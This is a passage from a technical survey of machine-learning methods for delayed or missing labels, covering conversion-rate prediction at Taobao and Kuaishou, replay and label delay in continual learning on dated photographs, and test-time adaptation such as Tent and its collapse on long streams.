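The extra positives make the kinds of customers who buy late appear more often in the training data than in the traffic. A method called DEFER (2021) therefore also adds a second copy of each click that turned out to be a true negative. Among the older methods that Luo and colleagues tested, DEFER came closest to the ideal model on purchases that customers keep.

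*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids duplicates. When a label changes, the method estimates how the model's weights would have differed if the click had been a positive from the start, and adds that difference to the current weights. The estimate uses the loss function's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model, so the method finds the weight change by solving a smaller optimisation problem. The estimate is an approximation that holds only when the changed clicks are a small part of the data.

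The *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) trains on what customers do between the click and the purchase, such as putting an item in a basket, and gives more weight to signals that are both timely and informative. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses separate models to predict purchases in different periods after the click, such as day 1, day 2 and days 8 to 30, so slow labels delay only the model that needs them. *Personalized Interpolation* estimates the conversion rate for any period from existing predictions for a shorter and a longer one, so the platform doesn't need a dedicated delay model.

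These proxies work as long as their relation to the final purchase is stable. If a promotion leads people to fill baskets and abandon them, an early signal will mislead the model before the late label can correct it. *DMRL* (2026) also describes DelayAdapter, a method that treats the problem as domain adaptation. It uses old clicks with final labels as the source and recent clicks as the unlabelled target, and does not use the provisional labels.

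### Taobao: a purchase that the customer may return

Customers also return things they have bought, and a platform that ranks advertisements by purchases alone will promote products that people buy and return. Luo and colleagues therefore predict the *net* conversion rate, the probability that a customer buys and does not ask for a refund. This adds a second delay, the wait for a possible refund request, which turns a positive label back into a negative. A click might count as a negative on Monday, as a positive on Tuesday when the customer buys, and as a negative again on Friday when the customer requests a refund.

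Their public dataset, CASCADE, contains 41.0 million clicks on Taobao over 25 days, with the times of 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. Refunds are more common than in the real business because the sample deliberately favours active users who return a lot. A purchase counts if it comes within three days of the click, and a refund if it comes within three days of the purchase, so even the final labels leave out later refunds.

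One finding from the data is that a model should predict the two events separately and combine them as

P(kept purchase) = P(purchase) · (1 − P(refund | purchase))

A model that directly predicted kept purchases ranked clicks almost as well as the two-part model (AUC 0.7514 against 0.7525), but it overestimated the number of kept purchases by 24%, compared with 4% for the two-part model. For bidding, the difference in overestimation matters more than the difference in ranking.

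The full method, TESLA, waits 15 minutes after a click for a purchase and 15 minutes after a purchase for a refund. It applies the weights of Yang and colleagues at each stage and adds a second loss that trains the model to rank buyers above non-buyers, with more weight on fast buyers. The experiment trained each method on successive 15-minute segments and tested it on the clicks of the next segment. For kept purchases, the AUC was 0.7353 without updates, 0.7476 with daily training on complete labels, 0.7552 for DEFER, 0.7588 for TESLA and 0.7643 for an ideal model with perfect labels. TESLA closed 81% of the gap between no updates and the ideal model, and DEFER closed 69%.

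The correction for late refunds contributed little of this. Adding the refund wait and its weights to a version with none of the refund components raised the AUC by 0.0009. Partly sharing the network between the two predictions then added 0.0024, and the ranking loss added another 0.0009. Accuracy was highest with a wait of about 70 minutes for purchases, and waiting more than about 15 minutes for refunds reduced it. Luo and colleagues report no live test, so the effect on Taobao's revenue is unknown.

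### Kuaishou: one stream for clicks and another for purchases

All the methods that add late positives use a late purchase to update the conversion model itself, although the purchase reflects a click from days or weeks ago. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, a system at the video company Kuaishou, keep the two kinds of evidence apart. Their starting point is a factorisation:

p_o(x) = p_v(x) · F(o | x)

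Here p_v is the probability of a purchase within 30 days (the long period v), which the platform wants to estimate, and p_o is the probability of a purchase within one hour (the short period o). F(o | x) is the share of eventual buyers who buy within that hour. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days and 30% of those purchases come in the first hour, then 3% of clicks lead to a purchase in the first hour.

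The platform can observe the 3% an hour after the clicks, when the one-hour label is final, so this data stream has no fake negatives. But the 3% alone does not determine p_v, because a p_v of 6% with half of the buyers acting in the first hour would also produce 3%. The platform learns about F from a second stream, the purchases, each of which shows how long one buyer took.

That record of delays is biased whenever traffic changes. Suppose that half of all buyers buy on the day they click and half on the next day. Yesterday had 1,000 clicks, today has 5,000, and 10% of clicks convert. Today's 300 purchases include 250 from today's clicks and 50 from yesterday's, so 83% of buyers appear to buy on the day they click. TWICE corrects for this by dividing each group of purchases by the number of buyers expected from that day's clicks, 500 for today and 100 for yesterday. Both ratios are one half,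 which matches the true pattern.

To compute the expected numbers, the system stores the time, a group label and one predicted purchase probability for every click of the past 30 days. It needs a click's full set of inputs only until the one-hour label is ready, and it doesn't use the stored probabilities to answer live requests. Each group label combines ten general properties of the advertisement and its audience. If the system grouped clicks by every available input, most groups would contain a single click, and the model would learn nothing from comparing purchases within a group.

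Each incoming purchase updates only the delay model, and the one-hour labels update only the conversion model. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this rule by letting purchases update both models, which lowered the AUC on Kuaishou's data from 0.9185 to 0.9153.

They also measured how much of the gap between naive one-hour labels and perfect labels each method closed, in terms of AUC:

| Method | Criteo data | Kuaishou data |
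|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: short wait, late positives, weights | 43.8% | 36.0% |
| *Personalized Interpolation* | 49.0% | 42.7% |
| Ding and colleagues: direct change to the model's weights | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| MISS: several waiting periods combined | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| TWICE | 81.8% | 72.7% |

The ranking of the older methods is less certain than it looks in the table. MISS came second here, but in Luo and colleagues' test on CASCADE it barely beat adding late purchases without weights. The absolute gap in AUC is also small, at 0.0073 on the Criteo data and 0.0150 on Kuaishou's.

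The live test is stronger evidence. The new system handled 10% of Kuaishou's traffic for eight days, and the team waited until 30 days after the last click to compute the results. Revenue rose by 1.858%, conversions by 2.061%, and expected revenue, which the auction calculates from the model's own predictions, by 2.486%. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases improved from 0.961 to 0.990. A prediction still takes 36 milliseconds, and training an update still takes four minutes. Preparing the data takes 25 minutes instead of 20, which fits within the hourly schedule. Kuaishou now uses the system for all its traffic. The 2% gain is much smaller than Twitter's 55%, but the system it replaced already corrected for delayed purchases.

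### Where the corrections fail

The Twitter weights rely on purchases arriving at the same rate as the clicks that produce them. Yang and colleagues point out that this fails at the start of a promotion, when clicks rise at once and most purchases follow later. Suppose an hour normally has 1,000 clicks and 100 late purchases from earlier clicks. If a sale brings 5,000 clicks in its first hour, the stream contains 5,000 negatives and still only 100 positives, and the weighted loss pulls the prediction from 10% towards 100 / 5,000, or 2%. The platform would then bid less for these advertisements just as customers became more interested. After the sale, the predictions become too high, because purchases from the rush keep arriving while the number of new clicks falls.

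Short waits reduce this problem, but then the weights depend on an estimate of how many purchases are still to come. Yang and colleagues make this estimate with two extra classifiers, trained on data about 30 days old because its labels are final. If delays have lengthened since then, the weights are out of date. In the example with p = 0.1, suppose the classifiers learned that 40% of purchases come after the wait, but the true share is now 80%. By their formula for this bias, the model settles at 9.6% instead of 10%. Without weights on the negatives it would settle at 9.3%, so the outdated weights still remove about half of the error.

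TWICE also depends on the model's earlier predictions, because it stores each click's score once and never revises it. It uses only the ratios between days, so an error that affects every score equally cancels out, but one that affects only some days distorts the estimate. In the earlier example, if the model had predicted 250 buyers from today's clicks instead of 500, TWICE would estimate that two thirds of buyers act on the same day instead of half. Li, Sha and colleagues tested a cruder version that counted clicks instead of using their scores. Its AUC on Kuaishou's data was 0.0018 lower, but it still beat MISS. This suggests that the method can work with inaccurate scores, but the test did not cover scores that become less accurate over time.

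Changes in the delays themselves are harder to handle. TWICE assumes that, within a group, buyers take about as long this week as they did over the past month. Suppose a new one-click checkout raises the share of buyers who act in the first hour from 30% to 45%, while the overall conversion rate stays at 10%. The first-hour rate rises from 3% to 4.5%, and a model that still divides by 0.30 will predict a conversion rate of 15% and bid 50% too much. The stream of purchases will also contain more fast buyers, but the same would happen if the checkout had attracted additional customers. Only the number of purchases in the following days and weeks can distinguish the two explanations, so until then the delay limits how far the error can be reduced, as it did for the shop with late labels.

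## Recognising dated photographs: replay, computing budgets and label delay

Researchers who work with dated photographs can choose how late the labels arrive, whereas an advertising platform has to accept whatever delay its customers produce. The researchers show a model an archive of labelled pictures in date order and withhold each label for as long as they like. The labels are final when they arrive, so the experiment separates the effect of delay from the effect of provisional labels. Image models also take a lot of computing to train, and researchers have used the same archives to compare methods given the same amount of computing.

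Four archives recur in this work:

- **CLOC** (Continual Localization) has 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014. The model predicts in which of 712 places each one was taken.
- **Google Landmarks**, in the version for continual learning, has about 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, in order of upload.
- **Functional Map of the World** has satellite images from 2002 to 2017, and the model predicts the type of land use.
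- **Yearbook** has 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013. The model predicts whether the student is male or female.

In Landmarks, old labels remain correct and only the mix of pictures changes, since an old photograph of the Colosseum still shows the Colosseum. The change in Yearbook is closer to concept drift, because long hair was a reliable sign of a girl until boys began growing their hair long around 1970.

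### Replay

The simplest form of replay, which Ghunaim and colleagues ran on CLOC, repeats four operations at every step:

1. The model predicts the locations of 128 new photographs.
2. The true locations arrive, and the algorithm draws another 128 photographs at random from a *buffer*, a store of up to 40,000 earlier examples with their labels.
3. The model takes one training step on all 256 photographs together.
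4. The new photographs enter the buffer, and others leave it to make room.

The rule for discarding examples from the buffer determines which ones the model rehearses. A first-in-first-out buffer holds the most recent examples, and at CLOC's average pace 40,000 photographs cover about three days. *Reservoir sampling* instead keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. Once a buffer of size M is full, the t-th example enters with probability M/t and overwrites a random slot, so each example already in the buffer stays with probability 1 − 1/t. If an older example had probability M/(t − 1) of being in the buffer before this step, it now has probability M/t, the same as the new example.

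Accuracy on these streams depends heavily on replay. When Botos and colleagues trained without a replay buffer, on labels that came ten steps late, accuracy on Landmarks never rose above 0.6%, against 16.3% with replay. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), replay is still by far the most popular approach when new classes keep appearing.

### Comparisons at equal cost

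Researchers have proposed many refinements of replay, most of which need extra computing. Ghunaim and colleagues compared six methods with plain replay on a stream where new data keep arriving during training, so a method that needs k times as much computing as plain replay updates the model only once every k steps.

| Method | How it differs from plain replay | Relative cost | Online accuracy on CLOC |
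|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | Treats new and stored examples differently in the loss | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | Keeps outputs close to those of an earlier model | 4/3 | 18.7% |
| RWalk | Penalises abrupt changes to the weights | 2 | 16.1% |
| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| MIR | Selects which stored examples to replay | 5/2 | 11.9% |
| GSS | Selects a diverse set of examples to store | 6 | 9.1% |

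Accuracy falls almost steadily as methods need more computing. Slow methods lose accuracy because they train on fewer photographs and predict with an older model. To find out whether this explained the whole gap, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed plain replay to match each rival, so that it skipped the same batches and used the time for extra training steps on the data it had. It still beat every rival, by up to 3.5 percentage points, so the rivals' refinements were also a poor use of computing.

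They then tried a stream slow enough for every method to train on every batch, and gave plain replay extra steps so that it used as much computing as the method it was compared with. Plain replay beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. Unequal budgets can mislead, since RWalk beat plain replay when replay took a single step per batch but lost when replay could use the same amount of computing.

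Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, reached a similar result with a different design. They let every method store all the data and limited only the training. In one experiment, the model started with 1.2 million labelled images and received another 60,000 at each of 20 steps. At each step, the budget allowed 400 updates of 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images. By the fifth step the store held 1.5 million images, so a method could train on at most 40% of them.

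The baseline drew its training images from the store at random, with equal numbers from each class. Methods that chose images by more elaborate rules used part of their computing budget on the choice, so they got half as many updates as the baseline, and did significantly worse. *Distillation*, which trains the new model to reproduce the outputs of its predecessor as well as the labels, got two thirds as many updates as the baseline. The best distillation method scored 54.9% against the baseline's 55.9% when new images came in random order, and 26.4% against 35.7% on Landmarks. The final gap on Landmarks was 11.4 points with 40 updates per step and 3.9 with 400, so distillation may catch up at a larger budget.

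Prabhu and colleagues justify unlimited storage by its low price. Keeping CLEAR, another benchmark of dated images, in cloud storage costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. Their finding applies where storage is much cheaper than training. On a device with little memory, or under rules that forbid keeping the data, the more elaborate methods may still be worth the computation they require.

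Training only the last layer of the network takes less computation, which allowed three times as many updates for the same budget. On Landmarks, this ended 23.7 points behind training the whole model when the network had ordinary pretraining, and 9.5 points behind when it had also been pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Training only the last layer of the Instagram-pretrained network also beat training all of the ordinary one, by 8.1 points on average, so good pretraining can save much of the computation needed for an update.

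### Holding back the labels

In both studies the labels arrive immediately. Botos and colleagues kept the equal budgets and added a fixed label delay. At each step the model may train on any labelled examples and any newer unlabelled images, within its budget. One unit of budget is the computation needed for one training pass over a batch with ResNet18, a small image network. The main experiments allowed 2 units per step on CLOC, 8 on Landmarks, and 16 on the satellite and Yearbook streams.

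The baseline ignores the unlabelled images. It trains on the newest labelled batch together with a random batch from a buffer of 524,288 images, which is enough to hold all of Landmarks. Its online accuracy fell on every stream as the delay grew:

| Stream | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | What 100 steps correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% | About a day |
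| Landmarks | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% | 1.5% of the stream |
| Satellite | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% | Roughly half a year |
| Yearbook | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% | 34 years |

These figures come from the charts in the published paper. The text differs trivially for CLOC without delay, giving 20.2%, but it is inconsistent about the satellite losses, as was the preprint. One passage gives losses of 2.5, 3.2 and 4.4 points, and another gives 2.5, 5.2 and 7.4. Only the second set matches the charts.

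A step covers a very different length of time in the two datasets. CLOC has 296,119 steps over eight years, or about 100 a day, so its delays are roughly two and a half hours, half a day and a day. On Yearbook the same numbers of steps are 3, 17 and 34 years, and a 34-year wait for a label is unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a delay hurts portraits more than holiday photographs.

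Much of the accuracy lost on Yearbook also comes from a slow start. The stream has only about 260 steps, so with a delay of 100 the model has no labels for the first 38% of it and can only guess. A model that was right half the time until the first labels arrived, and 97% of the time afterwards, would average 79%, which accounts for 18 of the 34 points lost. The rest comes from outdated labels, especially around 1970. Botos and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as long hair and afros spread among male students, and that models with later labels dropped further and recovered more slowly.

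More computing helped less as label delay increased, at least on CLOC. In a separate set of runs, Botos and colleagues raised the budget from one unit to as many as twelve. With no label delay, accuracy on CLOC rose from 14.8% to over 25%. With a delay of 100 steps, it stayed between 9.3% and 9.6% at every budget. On Landmarks, extra computing still helped at the longest delay, raising accuracy from 3.4% to 12.8%. A team with late labels should test whether a larger budget helps on its own data before paying for one.

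### Training on pictures without labels

Botos and colleagues then tried three ways to use the pictures still waiting for labels: self-supervision, pseudo-labelling and test-time adaptation. *Self-supervision* trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as giving similar internal representations to two altered copies of one picture. Test-time adaptation here updated a temporary copy of the model, taking one step on the newest unlabelled batch just before the next prediction. The table below compares the best method of each kind with the baseline at a delay of 100 steps. The last row is a fourth method, which the next part explains.

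| Method | CLOC | Landmarks | Satellite | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 11.7% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Self-supervision | 11.6% | 12.7% | 53.6% | 65.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 11.5% | 12.1% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Test-time adaptation | 8.6% | 9.0% | 43.8% | 66.8% |
| Importance-weighted memory sampling | 13.1% | 22.9% | 58.9% | 64.6% |

On the three larger streams, none of the first three methods beat simply training on the late labels at any delay. On Yearbook, test-time adaptation beat this baseline at every delay, and the other two methods did so at the longest delay, but the gains were small compared with the 34 points lost.

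Self-supervision and pseudo-labels probably failed to beat the baseline because each takes two training passes where the baseline takes one, so at an equal budget it gets half as many updates. In a second test, on the first tenth of CLOC with a delay of ten steps, Botos and colleagues equalised the number of updates instead. The best self-supervised method reached 7.7% with one update per step, against 7.0% for the baseline, and 9.6% with five, against 7.5%. Even with equal updates, three of the six self-supervised methods did worse than the baseline.

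The second test also weakens the conclusion that late labels are always the better use of computing. The baseline with ten updates per step uses about as much computing as self-supervision with five, but it reached only 7.4%, against 9.6% for self-supervision. Once extra passes over old labels stop helping, a model may gain more from the new pictures. The main CLOC experiment had a budget of only two units, which is probably too small for this to happen.

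Test-time adaptation used one unit of the computing budget, which is half the budget on CLOC but only a sixteenth on the satellite stream. It still lost 12 points on the satellite stream, so the computation it requires doesn't explain the results. Botos and colleagues suggest that the stream breaks the assumptions behind these methods, which are designed for a model that has finished training and a good supply of pictures from a distribution that has stopped changing. Here the model was still learning, and each adaptation step used a single batch.

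Pseudo-labels did help in DT-GOL, Wang and You's two-model method, which handles one example at a time and only two classes. However, it trains a temporary model as well as the persistent one, and that extra training would have counted towards Botos and colleagues' computing budget.

### Choosing which memories to replay

The method that worked best on the larger streams uses the unlabelled pictures only to choose among labelled ones. Botos and colleagues call it *importance-weighted memory sampling*:

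1. The model predicts a label for each new picture.
2. The algorithm looks up the stored pictures whose true label matches that prediction.
3. It compares the new picture with each of them, using the network's internal representations.
4. It draws stored pictures at random, with a higher chance for the more similar ones, and trains the model on those.

For example, if many of today's pictures look like the Eiffel Tower in snow, the model trains on old, correctly labelled pictures of the Eiffel Tower, mostly snowy ones. If a prediction is wrong, the model trains on irrelevant pictures, but never on wrong labels. The search also takes little computation, because the algorithm saves each picture's representation when it first makes a prediction. On CLOC, training took 61 hours instead of 52.

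Botos and colleagues measured each method's benefit by dividing its gain over the baseline by the accuracy that the baseline had lost to the delay. On Landmarks, memory sampling recovered 100% of the loss at a delay of ten steps, 93% at 50 and 87% at 100. At the same delays, it recovered 140%, 67% and 45% on the satellite stream, and 33%, 19% and 16% on CLOC. On Yearbook, recovery never exceeded about 5%.

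The pattern fits the earlier distinction between shifts. The method changes the mix of old examples to resemble the current pictures, which is the right correction when the old labels still hold and the buffer contains suitable examples. Landmarks meets both conditions. But when long-haired boys first appear in Yearbook, the closest labelled matches in the buffer are likely to be girls. Many CLOC pictures, such as the close-ups of flowers and photographs of parties that Botos and colleagues show, contain no clue to their location, so a similar-looking picture in the buffer may come from the other side of the world.

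Part of the gain comes simply from training less on the newest labels. The baseline always trains on the newest labelled batch. When Botos and colleagues replaced that batch with a second random draw from the buffer, accuracy on Landmarks rose from 14.8% to 18.4% at a delay of ten steps, and from 13.1% to 17.3% at 100. Choosing similar memories raised it further, to 23.3% and 22.2%, so more than 40% of the improvement came from the first change. Because the newest labels arrive late, they describe neither the present nor the stream as a whole, and repeated training on them makes the model overfit to one past period.

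The recovery figures also overstate how much of the delay's effect the method undoes. They compare it with an undelayed model that uses ordinary replay, and better sampling might have improved that model too. On held-out Landmarks pictures from the whole stream, the undelayed model scored 32%, while memory sampling with labels ten steps late scored 57%. A model with older labels could hardly score so much higher unless the sampling helped regardless of the delay.

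### Runs of similar photographs

The CLOC model lost over 40% of its accuracy when labels arrived a day late, and half of that loss came within the first two and a half hours of delay. Places themselves do not change appearance that fast, but the mix of photographers could explain some of the loss, since it changes over a day as one continent goes to sleep and another wakes up. A more awkward explanation is Hammoud and colleagues' objection to online accuracy, that a model can score well by exploiting runs of photographs from the same place. It can no longer do this when labels arrive late.

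Botos and colleagues tested the final CLOC models on held-out photographs from across the stream. The undelayed model scored 6.9% and the baseline with a delay of 100 steps scored 6.4%, a gap of half a point compared with 8.6 points in online accuracy. They attributed the similar scores to the poor quality of the data, and the test measures memory of the past more than skill on the newest pictures. Still, the undelayed model's advantage in online accuracy seems to have come mostly from short-lived information about who was uploading at the time.

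Whether using that information counts as skill depends on the application. A photo service that learned the true location of each picture within seconds could reasonably use it to guess the next one in the album. If the locations take a day to arrive, the album is complete by then, and the 20.3% is not a realistic target for any method. The same doubt applies to Ghunaim and colleagues' ranking, since a compute-heavy method that is a few steps late also misses the runs. It doesn't apply to Prabhu and colleagues, who scored every method on a separate test set. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* notes that continual learning research rarely uses online accuracy and normally relies on held-out examples.

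### Labels that never come

A fixed delay assumes that annotators keep pace with the stream. Suppose 128 pictures arrive per step and annotators can label 32. If they label the pictures in order, at step t they are working on those from step t/4, so the delay is 3t/4 and keeps growing. They can hold it constant only by leaving three quarters of the pictures unlabelled. On their project page, *Label Delay in Continual Learning*, Botos and colleagues list this as a limit of the experiment and add that choosing which pictures to label then becomes a strategic decision that can strongly affect accuracy.

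Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning on a Diet*, studied streams where only a small share of the pictures have labels and each step has a fixed computing budget. Methods that had done well with full labels did very poorly, partly because they overfitted to the few labelled examples. The proposed method, DietCL, divides the budget between labelled and unlabelled pictures, and it outperformed the others by a wide margin on streams including CLOC and Landmarks. Training on unlabelled pictures therefore seems worthwhile when labels are scarce. When labels are only delayed, the baseline still has plenty of old ones to learn from.

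### Memories that go out of date

Replay also assumes that old examples are still worth rehearsing. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a class returns with a new appearance, as if a model had learned "cat" from kittens and was then shown adult cats. They call this concept drift, although it isn't in the narrow sense, because a kitten is still a cat. They simulated it by reintroducing classes from standard image collections with the pictures severely transformed.

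Reservoir sampling is slow to replace the old pictures. Suppose a buffer holds 5,000 images, 50 from each of 100 classes, and 500 new images of one class arrive. By Ashrafee and colleagues' formula, each old image has a chance of about 1 − exp(−500/5,000), or 9.5%, of being overwritten. About 45 of that class's 50 outdated images therefore remain, and they pull the weights back towards the old appearance at every update.

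Adaptive Memory Realignment compares the old and new pictures of each class by how uncertain a fixed, pretrained network is about them. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of uncertainty, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the algorithm replaces the stored pictures of that class with new ones. It leaves the stored pictures of other classes unchanged. With a buffer of 500 images and 100 classes, the replacement takes about five labelled pictures per changed class, whereas retraining on all the new examples takes 500. Accuracy was close to that of full retraining in all the main experiments.

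Ashrafee and colleagues also found that a larger buffer made the damage from drift worse, because it kept old examples for longer. But on CLOC, raising the buffer from 10,000 to 40,000 photographs improved plain replay from 18.1% to 20.3%. The results probably differ because an old photograph of Rome is still useful for recognising Rome, while the transformed images had little in common with the earlier ones. Natural changes in appearance are usually milder than the simulated change, so most buffers would need less pruning than this experiment suggests.

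The method needs labels promptly because it uses them to pick out the new pictures of cats, which it compares with the old ones. If labels come 100 steps late, both the alarm and the refill come at least 100 steps late, and the model keeps replaying outdated examples in the meantime.

In other tasks, the newest labels are the least reliable. *SEED* (2026), a malware detection method, waits 1, 3 or 11 months before adding new examples to the buffer, because antivirus verdicts can take that long to settle. If a wrong label enters the buffer, replay trains the model on it repeatedly. Waiting makes the stored labels more accurate, but it also means that the newest examples in the buffer are at least a month old, which is a problem if the software has changed since.

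## Classifying degraded images with no labels at all: test-time adaptation

Dated photographs eventually get labels, but pictures from a wildlife camera with a fogged lens may never get any, because nobody goes through them afterwards. An update can then use only the foggy pictures themselves. Test-time adaptation is meant for this situation.

The usual test for test-time adaptation is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. The corruptions change the images but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

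*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classifies 76.1% of clean images but an average of only about 18% of images degraded at the highest severity. At that severity, accuracy ranges from 59.1% on images that are too bright to 2.6% on images with impulse noise.

### How Tent adapts

Most methods in this field build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed to work on any trained network with normalisation layers. Each such layer receives signals from many channels, and a channel typically responds to one visual feature, such as edges. The layer rescales every signal x as

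x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights. In ordinary use μ and σ come from the training data. Tent changes this in five steps:

1. It discards the stored μ and σ and computes new ones from the current batch, usually 64 images.
2. The network predicts the class of each image with the new values.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c · log p_c, where p_c is the probability given to class c, and averages it over the batch.
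4. It changes γ and β in every normalisation layer by a small gradient step that lowers this average. These are under 1% of the network's weights, and the rest stay fixed.
5. It moves on to the next batch, which is the first to benefit from the new γ and β.

The first step alone corrects a lot. Suppose the edge channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers them to 6 and 1. A foggy image with a signal of 7 has sharper edges than most other foggy images. Normalizing with the old statistics would give −1.5, a sign of unusually few edges, while the new statistics give +1.

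At the highest severity, Sreeram and colleagues measured an accuracy of 18.2% with no adaptation, 31.7% with recomputed statistics and 42.9% with Tent, so Tent's two halves contribute about equally to its gain. CMF, the most accurate method they compared, reached 49.1%. Adaptation recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost to the corruptions.

### Confident mistakes

The entropy step needs no label because it only makes the network surer of what it already predicts. Suppose a gradient step acts directly on the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With a step size of 1, it raises the score of class c by p_c · (log p_c + H), which is positive for likely classes and negative for unlikely ones. Two photographs with three possible classes show the effect:

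| | Photograph of a cat | Photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, fox before the step | 60%, 30%, 10% | 90%, 8%, 2% |
| Entropy before | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Cat, dog, fox after the step | 68%, 24%, 8% | 93%, 5.5%, 1.5% |
| Entropy after | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Entropy falls by about 0.09 in both cases. The probability of the correct answer rises for the first photograph and drops from 8% to 5.5% for the second.

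Tent relies on the first case being more common. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy are more often right, and because all 64 images share the same γ and β, a change that suits most of them tends to help the others. With a single image, there are no other images to constrain the change, and the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to the class the model already ranks highest.

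Tent can also fail with full batches if the network starts out mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on photographed house numbers and adapted it to handwritten digits, which cut its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. Adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers was harder. The network began with an error rate of 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. Two older methods that also trained on the labelled source data reached 45.5% and 38.7% on the same task.

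### Collapse on long streams

Tent's objective does not prevent a network from predicting "cat" with complete confidence for every image, which would give an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Each confident mistake changes the shared weights slightly and makes similar mistakes more likely in the next batch. After enough batches, the network may predict only a few classes, a failure known as *collapse*.

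Replay, the usual protection against forgetting, is not available here. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the setting assumes no access to the source data, so the original weights are the only record of what the network knew.

Early experiments were too short to reveal the problem. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced streams of 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length, in which one corruption gradually fades into another while the difficulty stays constant. All but one of the published methods tested ended up less accurate than the unadapted network. The exception, EATA, also did worse than the unadapted network on the medium-difficulty stream when the network was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50.

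Their own method, RDumb, restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. It beat all the other methods on average, although in one stream it reset the network 117 times, each time discarding everything learned since the last reset.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) later tested newer methods on the same benchmark in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. The first three rows below come from Press and colleagues and the others from Lim and colleagues, whose unadapted network scored within half a point of the earlier figures.

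| Method (ResNet-50) | Easy stream | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA: entropy steps on selected images | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 batches | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, partial resets when needed | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID: weights averaged with the original | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
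| ROID, partial resets when needed | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Recomputing the statistics never causes collapse, because each batch starts afresh. The danger comes from the gradient steps, whose errors add up.

### Filtering, averaging and resetting

**Filtering** skips images whose predictions have high entropy. A common threshold is 0.4 times the maximum, which for 1,000 classes is 0.4 · ln 1,000, or about 2.8. This removes doubtful images but keeps confident mistakes. In the example above, the threshold would be 0.44, so the model would skip the correctly classified cat and train on the misclassified dog. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds small random changes to the network's last layer to try to catch such cases. Images whose predictions vary a lot under these changes get less weight in the update, however confident the network was.

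**Averaging** pulls the weights back towards the original ones at every step. ROID does this and stayed more accurate than the unadapted network on all three long streams. CMF, which did best on the short tests, also lets the reference weights move with the adapted ones. It did as well as ROID on the easy and medium streams, but its accuracy fell to 0.9% on the hard one, perhaps because reference weights that move can accumulate errors too.

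**Resetting** the model to its original weights removes accumulated errors, but also anything useful it learned while adapting. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), accuracy drops sharply after every periodic reset, and the best interval varies from case to case. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when the predictions in a batch are more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. The larger the excess, the more layers they reset, starting from the output, where errors appear first. An additional penalty keeps important weights close to their past averages.

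On the hard stream, the concentration measure correlated with accuracy at 0.88, so it is a reasonable warning sign when there are no labels. False alarms also seem harmless, because accuracy rose when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to provoke unnecessary resets.

The researchers used labelled examples to choose the settings for these methods. Press and colleagues used four held-out corruptions to pick the interval of 1,000, and Lim and colleagues used 5% of one hard stream. An operator with no labels has to trust that the settings will work on new data, as Lim and colleagues' settings did on their three other benchmarks.

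### Batches that mislead

The new statistics are reliable only if the batch contains a representative mix of classes. Suppose a channel responds to stripes, with an average signal of 10 over mixed animals and 14 for zebras. In a batch of only zebras the mean is 14, so normalisation gives a typical zebra the same value that an animal with average stripes would get in a mixed batch.

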